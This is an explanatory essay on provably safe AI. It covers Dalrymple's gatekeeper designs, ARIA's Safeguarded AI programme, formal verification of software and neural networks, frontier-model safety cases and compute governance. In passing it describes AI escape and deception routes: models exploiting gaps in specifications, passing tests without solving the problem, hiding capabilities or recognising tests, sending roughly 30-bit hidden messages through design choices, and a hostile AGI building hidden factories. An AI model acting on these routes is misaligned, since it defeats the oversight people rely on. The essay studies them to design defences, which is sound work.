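One remedy is to watch for signs that the model is failing. A monitor could detect a sudden jump in frequency and hand control to a backup that probably performs less well but whose proof relies on weaker assumptions. Simply switching the AI off might be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. The operator could also approve the controller for an hour at a time and verify it again with fresh data. These measures suit a power grid, where a bad assumption tends to show up within seconds. They would help much less with an AI that designs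 medicines, because the first sign of a mistake might be an illness that appears ten years later.

A more basic objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right. They also argue that an AI can carry out dangerous plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, in which case people could build an accurate model too. This is less convincing, because an AI could find one dangerous plan that works, and correct it along the way, without a model good enough to rule out every other kind of harm.

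Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the world model would have to support proofs of claims such as "the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%", not forecast the weather 15 years ahead. He expects that to be possible because good scientific theories are fairly simple, even if the machines people build with them are not. But he thinks thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists would have to audit the model. Physics alone would not be enough, since whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics.

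### Writing down what counts as harm

Suppose a storm is about to cut off 100 homes, and the grid controller can save them by cutting off 50 others. A specification that limits the total number of homes without power allows this. Dalrymple gives an example of a specification that instead limits the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Under that specification, the controller may have to let the 100 homes lose power.

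Both specifications are precise, and a verifier could check either. Mathematics can't settle which is better, so somebody has to choose on behalf of everyone the grid serves. Dalrymple's programme set aside money for social scientists to study how affected groups could make such choices together. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a written specification an advantage because regulators and the public could at least read and dispute it, which they can't do with the habits a model learns in training.

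The specification has to be worded very accurately, because a capable AI will search hard for ways to satisfy it. A grid company might use the number of complaints as a measure of harm, which would ordinarily work well enough. But an AI that minimises complaints could do so by making it harder to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

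Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to make the task easier. A specification can be deliberately strict, ruling out some harmless actions along with the harmful ones. It can apply to the whole system instead of each part, since "the car hits nobody" is much easier to define than "the camera software correctly recognises every pedestrian". It should also be possible to satisfy completely, unlike "make as much money as possible", so that the AI gains nothing by pushing further. AI could also help draft specifications, for example by finding cases like the storm where two candidates disagree.

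These methods work best for narrow tasks. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the world model would have to predict what each user will do with the advice. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

### Four designs

Dalrymple, who publishes as "davidad", first described his plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). AI services would help people build a world model and express what they wanted in the model's language. A program would then look for an AI policy that struck a fair bargain between different groups, and their representatives would vote on whether to carry it out. If approved, the policy could act on a planetary scale for some decades, up to a limit set by a founding coalition, to end the period in which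 somebody could cause a catastrophe with AI.

The plan depended on four hypotheses:

- People can build and fully understand a world model accurate enough for the task.
- There is an understandable list of warning signs such that keeping them all near zero makes a catastrophe very unlikely.
- Verification becomes practical soon enough, and cheap enough, for a sufficiently strong coalition to prefer this approach.
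- A time limit can stop the AI from making changes that nobody could later undo.

Dalrymple thought that if any of these hypotheses were false, people would find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is plausible for the third hypothesis, because if it were false, nobody could produce the proof. It is doubtful for the first, because a world model that leaves out something important may look complete. A commenter raised the related problem that a system capable enough to find a good plan will also tend to exploit weaknesses in the theorem, because a plan that relies on a gap in the world model may score better than one that doesn't.

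By 2024 the design had narrowed from one plan for the planet to separate gatekeepers, each protecting a single application such as a power grid or a supply chain. Developers would make three versions of a frontier model. One would help experts write the world model and the specification, another would search for proofs, and the third would be the controller, trained so that its behaviour was easy to verify. People would audit the world model and the specification, but they would not need to trust any of the three AI systems.

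Tegmark and Omohundro rely on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with its own proof. Powerful chips would run nothing else, so the gatekeeper would be part of the computer. The plan starts with simple components, such as sensors and memory chips, and combines their proofs into proofs for large systems. Starting with the hardware matters because attackers have broken formally verified software by interfering with the physical machine. Dalrymple would keep small neural networks and put bounds on what they do, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly replace neural networks with ordinary programs that AI had written or had extracted from a trained network.

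Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2024 paper, proposed an AI that takes no actions, an idea he developed in 2025 under the name Scientist AI. It would look for theories that explain its observations, keep track of how probable each one is, and answer questions by averaging over all of them. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm before another AI acts and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

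Suppose Scientist AI gives three theories probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and an action has a 0%, 1% and 40% chance of causing harm under each, respectively. The overall chance of harm is 0.25 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or 2.25%. With a limit of 1%, Scientist AI would block the action, while a system that used only the most probable theory would calculate the risk as zero.

Averaging in this way protects against overconfidence, a common fault of machine learning in unfamiliar situations. It can also give an answer when nobody can find a proof. But no computer can consider every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that the approximation should improve with more computing power and training. That gives reason to expect a good estimate, but no firm bound on the error at any particular moment. The average can also be badly wrong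 if the correct theory is missing from the list.

### The bet that everyone would join

A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI behind it. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that everything he did from 2022 to 2025 assumed that every player with enough computing power to be dangerous would use his method or an equivalent one. He did not think good intentions alone would bring this about. His 2024 thesis treats the choice as a game between two developers, each of which can either build only safeguarded AI or build ordinary AI.

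As a simplified example of the game, suppose that winning the race with ordinary AI is worth 100 and the loser gets 10. If there is a catastrophe, everyone gets 0. Suppose also that ordinary AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and safeguarded AI never causes one.

- If both race, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 0.5 × (100 + 10)/2 = 27.5.
- If only one races, it will almost certainly win and can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50, while the careful developer can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5.
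- If both are careful, each gets 100 multiplied by the share of AI's value that the safeguards preserve.

Dalrymple calculates that share from the number of years the restrictions last, T, and the fraction f of ordinary AI's profits that safeguarded AI can earn during those years. At an interest rate of 5.33%, money received T years from now is worth d = 1/1.0533ᵀ times as much as the same amount received today. The share is d + f(1 − d). His thesis gives three pairs of values for T and f, and the last two columns of the table follow from them.

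| | Years of restriction | Profits meanwhile | Share of value kept | Result with the payoffs above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Both prefer a race |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Both could stay careful |
| What would then be true | 10 | 17% | 66% | Both could stay careful |

A share of 23% gives each careful developer a payoff of 23, which is less than the 27.5 they expect from a race. At 54% or 66%, a developer whose rival is careful does better by being careful too, because breaking away is worth only 50. If the payoff from mutual caution is between 27.5 and 50, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, since both would prefer mutual caution but each is tempted to break away. Dalrymple wanted his programme to change the values in the first two columns, or at least what developers believed about them.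 A demonstration could persuade developers that safeguarded AI would arrive sooner and earn more than they thought.

Even in the favourable cases, a race remains possible, because a careful developer facing a racer gets a payoff of 5 and would do better by racing too. Each side therefore needs good evidence that the other is using the method. Proof certificates could provide some of this evidence, since rivals can check them without trusting each other, but a certificate for one system does not show that its owner has no other systems. The game also has only two players, and if there were twenty, each would have to be confident about nineteen others.

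The result also depends heavily on how dangerous the players think ordinary AI is. If they put the risk of a catastrophe at 10% instead of 50%, breaking away is worth 90, compared with 66 for mutual caution. If they put it at 5% and expect the loser to keep half of the winner's value, a race is worth 71 to each of them, and both would choose it even if they could make a binding agreement. A better gatekeeper cannot prevent this on its own, because the players also have to believe that they need one.

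### Safeguarded AI, from gatekeepers to software

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds unusually ambitious research, backed Dalrymple's programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. In 2024 the programme had three strands. The first would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates, the second would train AI to use those tools, and the third would test the results in industry.

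The strands had different rules about openness. The tools would be open-source, so that many countries and companies could eventually use them to check each other's systems. The machine-learning work would take place in one secure British institution under strict confidentiality agreements, and a board would decide what to release. Dalrymple wanted this secrecy because a method for making AI obey any specification would also work for someone with a harmful specification.

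The secure institution was never set up. ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit, and it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but it cancelled the competition in November 2025, close to the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon acquire most of the skills the institution was supposed to develop. He had also come to expect that none of the applicants would win.

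ARIA spent more on the tools instead and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections increasingly run over the public internet. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the tools. A model that writes ordinary code can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, but this is much harder when it has to prove that the code is correct in every case. But the same training would make the models more capable, and ARIA would have no say in how the companies used them.

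ARIA also scaled back its plan to put gatekeepers in charge of physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it dropped the second round of funding for such projects but let existing ones finish. Researchers on one project had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. ARIA had wanted to show that developers could offer advanced AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general-purpose chat service. That goal made sense only if companies might keep their riskiest models off the open market, and ARIA concluded that rapid progress had disproved that hypothesis.

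Dalrymple handed over the programme in spring 2026, after almost three years, and became its technical advisor. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents this as a normal change, since the agency appoints its directors for fixed terms. Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, succeeded him. In May she published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which confirms the move of the £18 million to tools. It also says that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

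Ammann starts instead from the problem that AI agents can write software far faster than people can check it, and argues that the programme should make checking faster. The programme's tools would let many agents work on proofs at once and would store a theorem only after a checker had accepted it. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, where any remaining mistakes would be. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites more teams to build security software in eight-week cycles, with specialists attacking each verified system to test its security.

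Software is a sensible place to begin because the world model is small, the specification is often clear, and the first users benefit even if nobody else joins in. The programme still hopes to reach power grids and medical devices later. But ARIA has postponed the demonstration that mattered most for the original bet, in which an AI controller would run something valuable, come with a proof of safety and outperform controllers without such a proof. Neither the cancellation nor the new thesis shows that this is impossible, but people who doubted it in 2024 have had no reason to change their minds.

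### Why Dalrymple gave up the premise

Dalrymple still thinks the method is technically feasible. China's chip-making effort was one reason he gave up the political premise, and time was another.

In 2022 he predicted that the method would take five to ten years, while some critics expected 30 to 60. His forecast has held up fairly well, but AI has advanced faster than he expected, so the first tools will come too late.

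He also thinks the perceived risk is too low. He told The Cognitive Revolution that if everyone believed AI had at least a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would be easy to agree not to build it. Few governments or companies believe that, and he thinks the risk has been getting lower since about 2024. Some of them would now rather race than have everyone slow down. This matches the game above, where racing beats mutual caution at a perceived risk of 5%, the upper limit of Dalrymple's own estimate. A serious accident that was clearly not just misuse could change people's minds, but he considers such an accident unlikely.

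Dalrymple is judging what other people believe, and he could be wrong. His interviewer, who was about to visit China, thought he might be more optimistic than Dalrymple about cooperation. But the plan needed nearly everyone to take part, so it would fail if Dalrymple were right about even one major country.

### Problems with one right answer

Dalrymple also says in the interview that if people did agree to keep a superintelligence contained, he would use it safely by asking it only questions with a single correct answer.

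Suppose engineers want a face mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. If a billion designs meet the requirements equally well, the AI could pick one with a hidden flaw, or use its choice to send a secret message of about 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. The engineers therefore add tiebreakers. The AI must choose the smoothest design that meets the requirements, then, among equally smooth designs, the one with the most even curvature, and so on through perhaps 50 criteria. It must also prove that these criteria leave only one design, so that it can only hand over that design or refuse.

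This prevents hidden messages, but the unique best design could still be dangerous if the specification left out a hazard. Dalrymple accepts this and would limit the method to tasks where people can reliably audit the list of hazards.

He estimates that tasks of this kind generate about 5 to 12% of GDP. He gave the figure in conversation without explaining how he reached it, so it is best taken as a rough guess, though he has thought about the problem for years. It is at least compatible with the 2024 thesis, which required safeguarded AI to deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

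If the same percentages applied to profits, the difference between 5% and 12% would matter fairly little under the thesis's formula. With ten years of restrictions, developers would keep 62% of AI's value at 5% and 64% at 12%. Whether the restrictions last ten years or thirty matters far more, because most of the value comes after they end. But the low percentage is a serious political problem, because governments would have to keep the most capable AI out of roughly nine tenths of the economy for those ten years. Voters would notice the missing growth long before anyone could show them a catastrophe that the restrictions had prevented.

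## What can be proved about AI systems today

A gatekeeper can release only work that somebody can prove safe. Over the past year, proofs about ordinary software have become much easier to produce, but proofs about neural networks still cover only small networks or narrow properties. Nobody has proved that a frontier model is safe in any general sense.

### Ordinary software

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do). In 2009, its developers completed a proof that its C code does what its specification describes. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. That is 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about two lines of code per person per working day. Very few software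 projects could devote that much labor to verification.

AI has greatly reduced the cost of formal software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

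The researchers started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests these libraries by "fuzzing". In fuzzing, a small test program feeds a library huge numbers of random inputs and checks for errors. This can find bugs but can't show that none are left. Claude had to prove that no input up to a certain size could cause an error in the same test program.

The proofs cover 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error (reading or writing memory it should not touch) or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all.

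These guarantees hold within a mathematical model of the computer. In the model, the program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V chip with a fixed amount of memory, and Linux behaves as the researchers described it.

| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the proofs | People | Claude |
| Time | 20 person-years | A few weeks |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About 180 million |
| What the proofs show | The kernel does what its specification describes | The test programs never crash on inputs under 64 MB |
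| What they assume | The compiler and the chip work correctly | The chip and Linux behave like the model |

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs overflow a buffer. Claude also wrote patches, so some of the proofs cover only the repaired code and don't protect people who still run the old version.

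The seL4 proof is much stronger, because a library that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks unwritten rules about how it should work, which rarely causes a failure that automated tools can detect. For example, an online shop may refund a customer twice without ever crashing. To prove that it pays each refund only once, somebody first has to write that rule down. Claude proved a property of this stronger kind for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, but a published standard already described the correct behaviour.

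Most servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V chips. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Like Claude's proofs, this proof covers the compiled program, so a compiler mistake can't invalidate it.

These proofs are useful for AI safety because models run inside ordinary software, and an AI has fewer ways to escape a container that has no memory errors. None of them describes how an AI model behaves, so an operator who wanted to contain a dangerous model could now get better guarantees about the container than about the model.

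### Bounding a neural network

Unlike code that programmers write for people to follow, a neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions using numbers learned in training, and usually nobody can identify the part that causes a particular behaviour. A verifier can still calculate with those numbers. One common method works out the range of values each layer can produce for a whole set of inputs at once.

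Suppose a tiny network controls a battery on a power grid. Its input x measures how far the frequency has fallen, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network has two neurons:

a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, 1 − x)

The output, a + b, is the power in megawatts that the battery supplies. The battery overheats above 1.6 megawatts, so the specification is that a + b is at most 1.6 for every x from 0 to 1.

The verifier first finds the range of each neuron. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so a lies between 0 and 1. Likewise, b lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 2, which is true but does not prove the specification. The bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to reach their maximum together, even though a is largest when x is 1 and b is largest when x is 0.

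The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the inputs in two:

- When x is between 0 and 0.5, a is 0 and b is at most 1, so the output is at most 1.
- When x is between 0.5 and 1, a is at most 1 and b is at most 0.5, so the output is at most 1.5.

Both results are below 1.6, which completes the proof. A cleverer method tracks how each neuron depends on x. On this range, a is never more than x, and b is exactly 1 − x, so this method shows without any splitting that the output is at most x + (1 − x) = 1. The best verifiers combine the two techniques, because splitting alone quickly requires too much computation. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs gives about a million pieces to check, and doing the same for 100 inputs gives more than 10³⁰.

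VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, held its sixth round in 2025. Its benchmarks have included networks with about 13,000 parameters that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. A verifier might prove that such a network never gives a certain piece of advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow. In other benchmarks, the verifier must prove that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. One of the largest networks is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. For this network, the verifier tries to prove that slight changes to one particular photograph do not change the label the network gives it.

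Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Even a verifier that could handle such a model would need a broader property to check. The VGG-16 property covers only one photograph at a time, but people want a chatbot to avoid harm even in conversations nobody has anticipated.

### Shorter proofs and rare failures

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, two of whom later worked on Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries, tried in 2024 to shorten proofs about neural networks by first understanding how the networks work. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest number in a short list. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running the model on all of them would prove exactly how accurate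 it is, but a network that takes longer inputs has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

A model trained to pick the largest number in a list does so by paying most attention to that number and copying it. Someone who knows this can prove a minimum accuracy by checking how strongly the model prefers larger numbers and how reliably it copies them. This takes far fewer calculations than testing every possible input, but it gives a looser bound. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models and found that a more faithful understanding of a model led to tighter bounds.

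The main obstacle to compact proofs was small errors in the networks that no explanation accounted for. These errors mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. Large models contain far more of them, so it is unclear whether compact proofs can work at that scale.

When a proof isn't possible, an estimate of how often a model fails may still help. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in ten million prompts. A test with a million random prompts would probably miss it. But suppose researchers discover that the failure occurs only in prompts with some unusual feature, which one prompt in 10,000 has. The model must then fail on one in 1,000 of those prompts, so testing 10,000 of them would produce about ten failures. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall rate of one in ten million.

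In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate the probability of a rare output in small language models. Searching for prompts that make the output more likely worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and both worked better than random sampling. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic later used a modest number of test prompts to forecast rare failures over a much larger number, in some cases about a thousand times as many.

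These are estimates, not bounds, because the search may have missed a different kind of failure. They also assume that researchers know what prompts the model will receive. An attacker who finds one prompt that works can send it every time, no matter how rarely ordinary users would type it.

### Frontier models

Companies still make safety claims about models they can't verify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the harm if the company had missed something.

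The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, alignment tests, and monitoring of how staff use the models. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that their capabilities may change suddenly as they grow. The report also includes Claude's own review of the argument. Unlike a proof by Claude, Claude's opinion of its own safety case cannot be checked without trusting Claude.

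METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

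The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

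A safety case that rests on limited capabilities gets weaker with every new model. Tests and monitoring can improve too, but each new model must be assessed again, and the assessment depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. A proof would avoid that problem, but nobody yet knows how to specify the property it would establish, so a regulator who required one would in effect ban frontier models.

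### Proofs about the physical world

A proof about a frontier model would still need to cover what happens outside the computer. In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about AI in the physical world, and that the best possible guarantees will cover only rough approximations of that world over short periods. Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark in 2023, replied at length.

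Dickson first objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules that a prover could use. Omohundro answered that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity provide one, since together they describe everything in ordinary human experience. A reader doubted that this helps, because nobody given only those theories could work out in detail how water freezes under pressure, and engineers rely on separate approximations and measurements for each kind of problem. The reader seems right, since even a complete theory is little use to a verifier that can't calculate with it.

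Omohundro's argument from engineering is better. The world has about five million bridges, and they rarely collapse, because engineers follow precise rules and know when their equations apply. AI could write those rules in a proof checker's language and supply a certificate that a new design obeys them, so the town buying the bridge would no longer have to trust that the designer followed them.

But the rules are meant for designers who want the bridge to stand. Another reader was fairly sure that somebody who wanted a bridge to collapse could design one that followed every rule. Omohundro accepted that today's rules would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of adversaries, but somebody has to specify that class, and an attack nobody thought of would still be outside the proof.

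Dickson also argued that many of the worst harms are too complicated to specify. To prove that a strand of DNA is harmless, a verifier would need a precise account of everything it might do to a human body. One reader gave an example from software, which is much easier to model. It is difficult but possible to prove that a program resists attack, because the proof concerns the program itself. But proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in an old database elsewhere on the internet would require a model of every system it might contact.

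Omohundro replied that he was not proposing to prove such things. He wanted software without security holes, encryption that can't be broken mathematically, and chips that don't leak secrets. These goals are worthwhile and much more realistic, but achieving them would protect people only from AI that attacks through infrastructure. A reader suggested that a hostile AGI could build its own hidden factories instead. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge" and said that his final designs require all AI to run on one proven infrastructure. His proposal therefore needs more central control than his list of modest proofs suggests.

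A third difficulty is that a proof covers only a design. Somebody still has to check that the installed machine matches the design, and that it still matches as parts wear out or people tamper with them. In March 2024, a container ship lost power and hit a bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six people and blocking the port for 11 weeks. On a circuit diagram, a power source never fails, so a proof based on the diagram would have found no fault with the ship.

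Omohundro said that proofs could not prevent physical failures, but could limit their probability and the damage they do. He also suggested keeping reliable electronic records of how each part was made and maintained. Such records would help an inspector, but the sensors that produce them are also hardware and need checking too. A reader who knew chip-making noted that, even at the design stage, engineers had spent thousands of person-years checking processors and could still formally verify only small parts of them.

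Omohundro reported in 2024 that experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and he thought this would make many safety applications possible. AI now proves theorems better than a human PhD. The applications so far have mostly been in software, where the world model is simple, roughly as one would expect from Dickson's view of the physical world.

### What undecidability rules out

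People sometimes argue that it is mathematically impossible to prove AI systems safe. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A similar argument shows that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it is safe.

Suppose a verifier V could correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. Someone could then write a program P that runs V on P's own code, does something harmful if V outputs "safe", and does nothing if V outputs "unsafe". V would be wrong about P either way, so no such verifier can exist. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2021 to argue that no algorithm can be guaranteed to contain every possible superintelligence.

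The argument applies only to a verifier that has to give a correct answer about every program. A gatekeeper doesn't need to do that, because it can reject any program it can't prove safe. It will then reject P along with some harmless programs. Linux already does this when users load small programs into the kernel. A verifier checks that each program will finish and stay within its permitted memory, and rejects any for which it can't confirm this. Programmers learn to write code that the verifier can check.

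Omohundro made the same point to Dickson. The developers he had in mind would design their systems to be verifiable from the start, so they would not have to verify arbitrary software. Undecidability does not prevent developers from designing such systems.

But he went too far in claiming that every safe system has a proof of its safety. He cited Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some programs run forever and never do harm, even though this can't be proved from the axioms. The claim is correct for a system that has a finite number of possible inputs and stops after a fixed number of steps, because a list of every possible run is a proof.

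A language model's reply to a prompt of limited length is finite in this sense, as long as the reply has a maximum length too. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the list of possible prompts includes about 10⁴⁷⁰ that are 100 words long. The obstacles to verifying such a model are therefore the amount of computation required and the missing specification. Better methods can reduce the computation, as they did for the battery, where keeping track of x made splitting unnecessary.

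### Cheap proofs, expensive specifications

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would make formal verification common, since a proof checker rejects any invalid proof that a model makes up. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days, writing 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

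Checking the proof was harder than it sounds. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile it on his own machine, as he recounts in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anthropic had to lend him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A government or a company can easily afford such a machine, but a volunteer who wants to check a rival's proof may need help. Lean also had a soundness bug, discovered in 2026, which is an error that can let a checker accept a proof of something false. Running important proofs through a second, independently written checker greatly reduces this risk.

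It is harder to check whether the proof is of the intended statement. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct at first sight: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

For harder theorems, an expert may have to read thousands of lines to understand the statement. When the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, the relevant definitions ran to about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate ones. Sometimes the code does not contain the result that readers expect. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

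Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's definitions are right is that Axiom proved the theorem from them, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false. Safety specifications lack this check, because if an engineer forgets to list a hazard, the specification becomes weaker and the proof becomes easier to find. An AI that searches for proofs would report success sooner, and nobody would have any reason to recheck the specification.

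Tolmach and Klaus (2026), two specialists at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, reach a similar conclusion about software in *The proof is in the spec*. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had an AI model translate a piece of software into Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this a real success at finding bugs. But it did not show that the software was correct, because a proof covers only the formal model and specification it is given, as MIRI had warned in 2013. They think the bottleneck is now choosing that model and specification.

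Theorem disagrees in part, arguing in *lf-lean* that for some kinds of task, people can write one specification and use it for any number of programs. When AI translates old code into a new language, for instance, the specification can always be that the new program behaves exactly like the old one. People then have the same amount to check whether AI translates ten programs or ten thousand. Theorem has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells this kind of work, but its project with Anthropic supports the argument, since "does not crash" served as the specification for all 239 test programs.

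So the bottleneck is gone for tasks where a general rule or an older program already defines success. These tasks cover much of the software that societies depend on and much of what a developer needs to contain an AI. The bottleneck remains for an AI that advises patients or designs medicines, where the specification has to define harm to people. Even if AI drafts that specification, someone who understands the hazards still has to read the draft and decide what is missing.

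## Enforcing and checking limits on separate developers

A regulator can limit the computing power (compute) that developers use to train their models, and companies can all keep to the same limit without merging. The hard part is checking that they do. A developer that slows down gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, so it will want good evidence that its competitors, including those in hostile countries, have slowed down too.

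### Why compute is the usual point of control

Anyone can copy an algorithm in seconds, but chips have to be made, shipped and installed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than algorithms or data: outsiders can detect large clusters of chips, governments can deny people access to them, inspectors can measure their capacity, and very few companies can make the chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones that train AI.

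Training also takes a lot of chips. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and an efficient training run gets perhaps 40% of that, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁶ calculations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 32,000 chips working for 90 days. With their servers, those chips draw about 45 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes, and a single building that uses that much power is hard to hide.

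The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored. Those chips would need about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations. But they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters, which takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Someone who could never train a frontier model could therefore still run one that another developer had released. Limits on compute can delay the development of a dangerous model, but they do little once its parameters are public.

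### How well the control works in 2026

China's shortage of chips is good evidence that export controls work. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

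Even 7% is a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts for its computers, enough for roughly 675,000 H100s. If all of them were used for a single run, they would reach 10²⁶ calculations in about four days, and a site with 7% of that capacity would take about two months. Chinese developers can therefore still train a very large model, although the shortage limits how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve.

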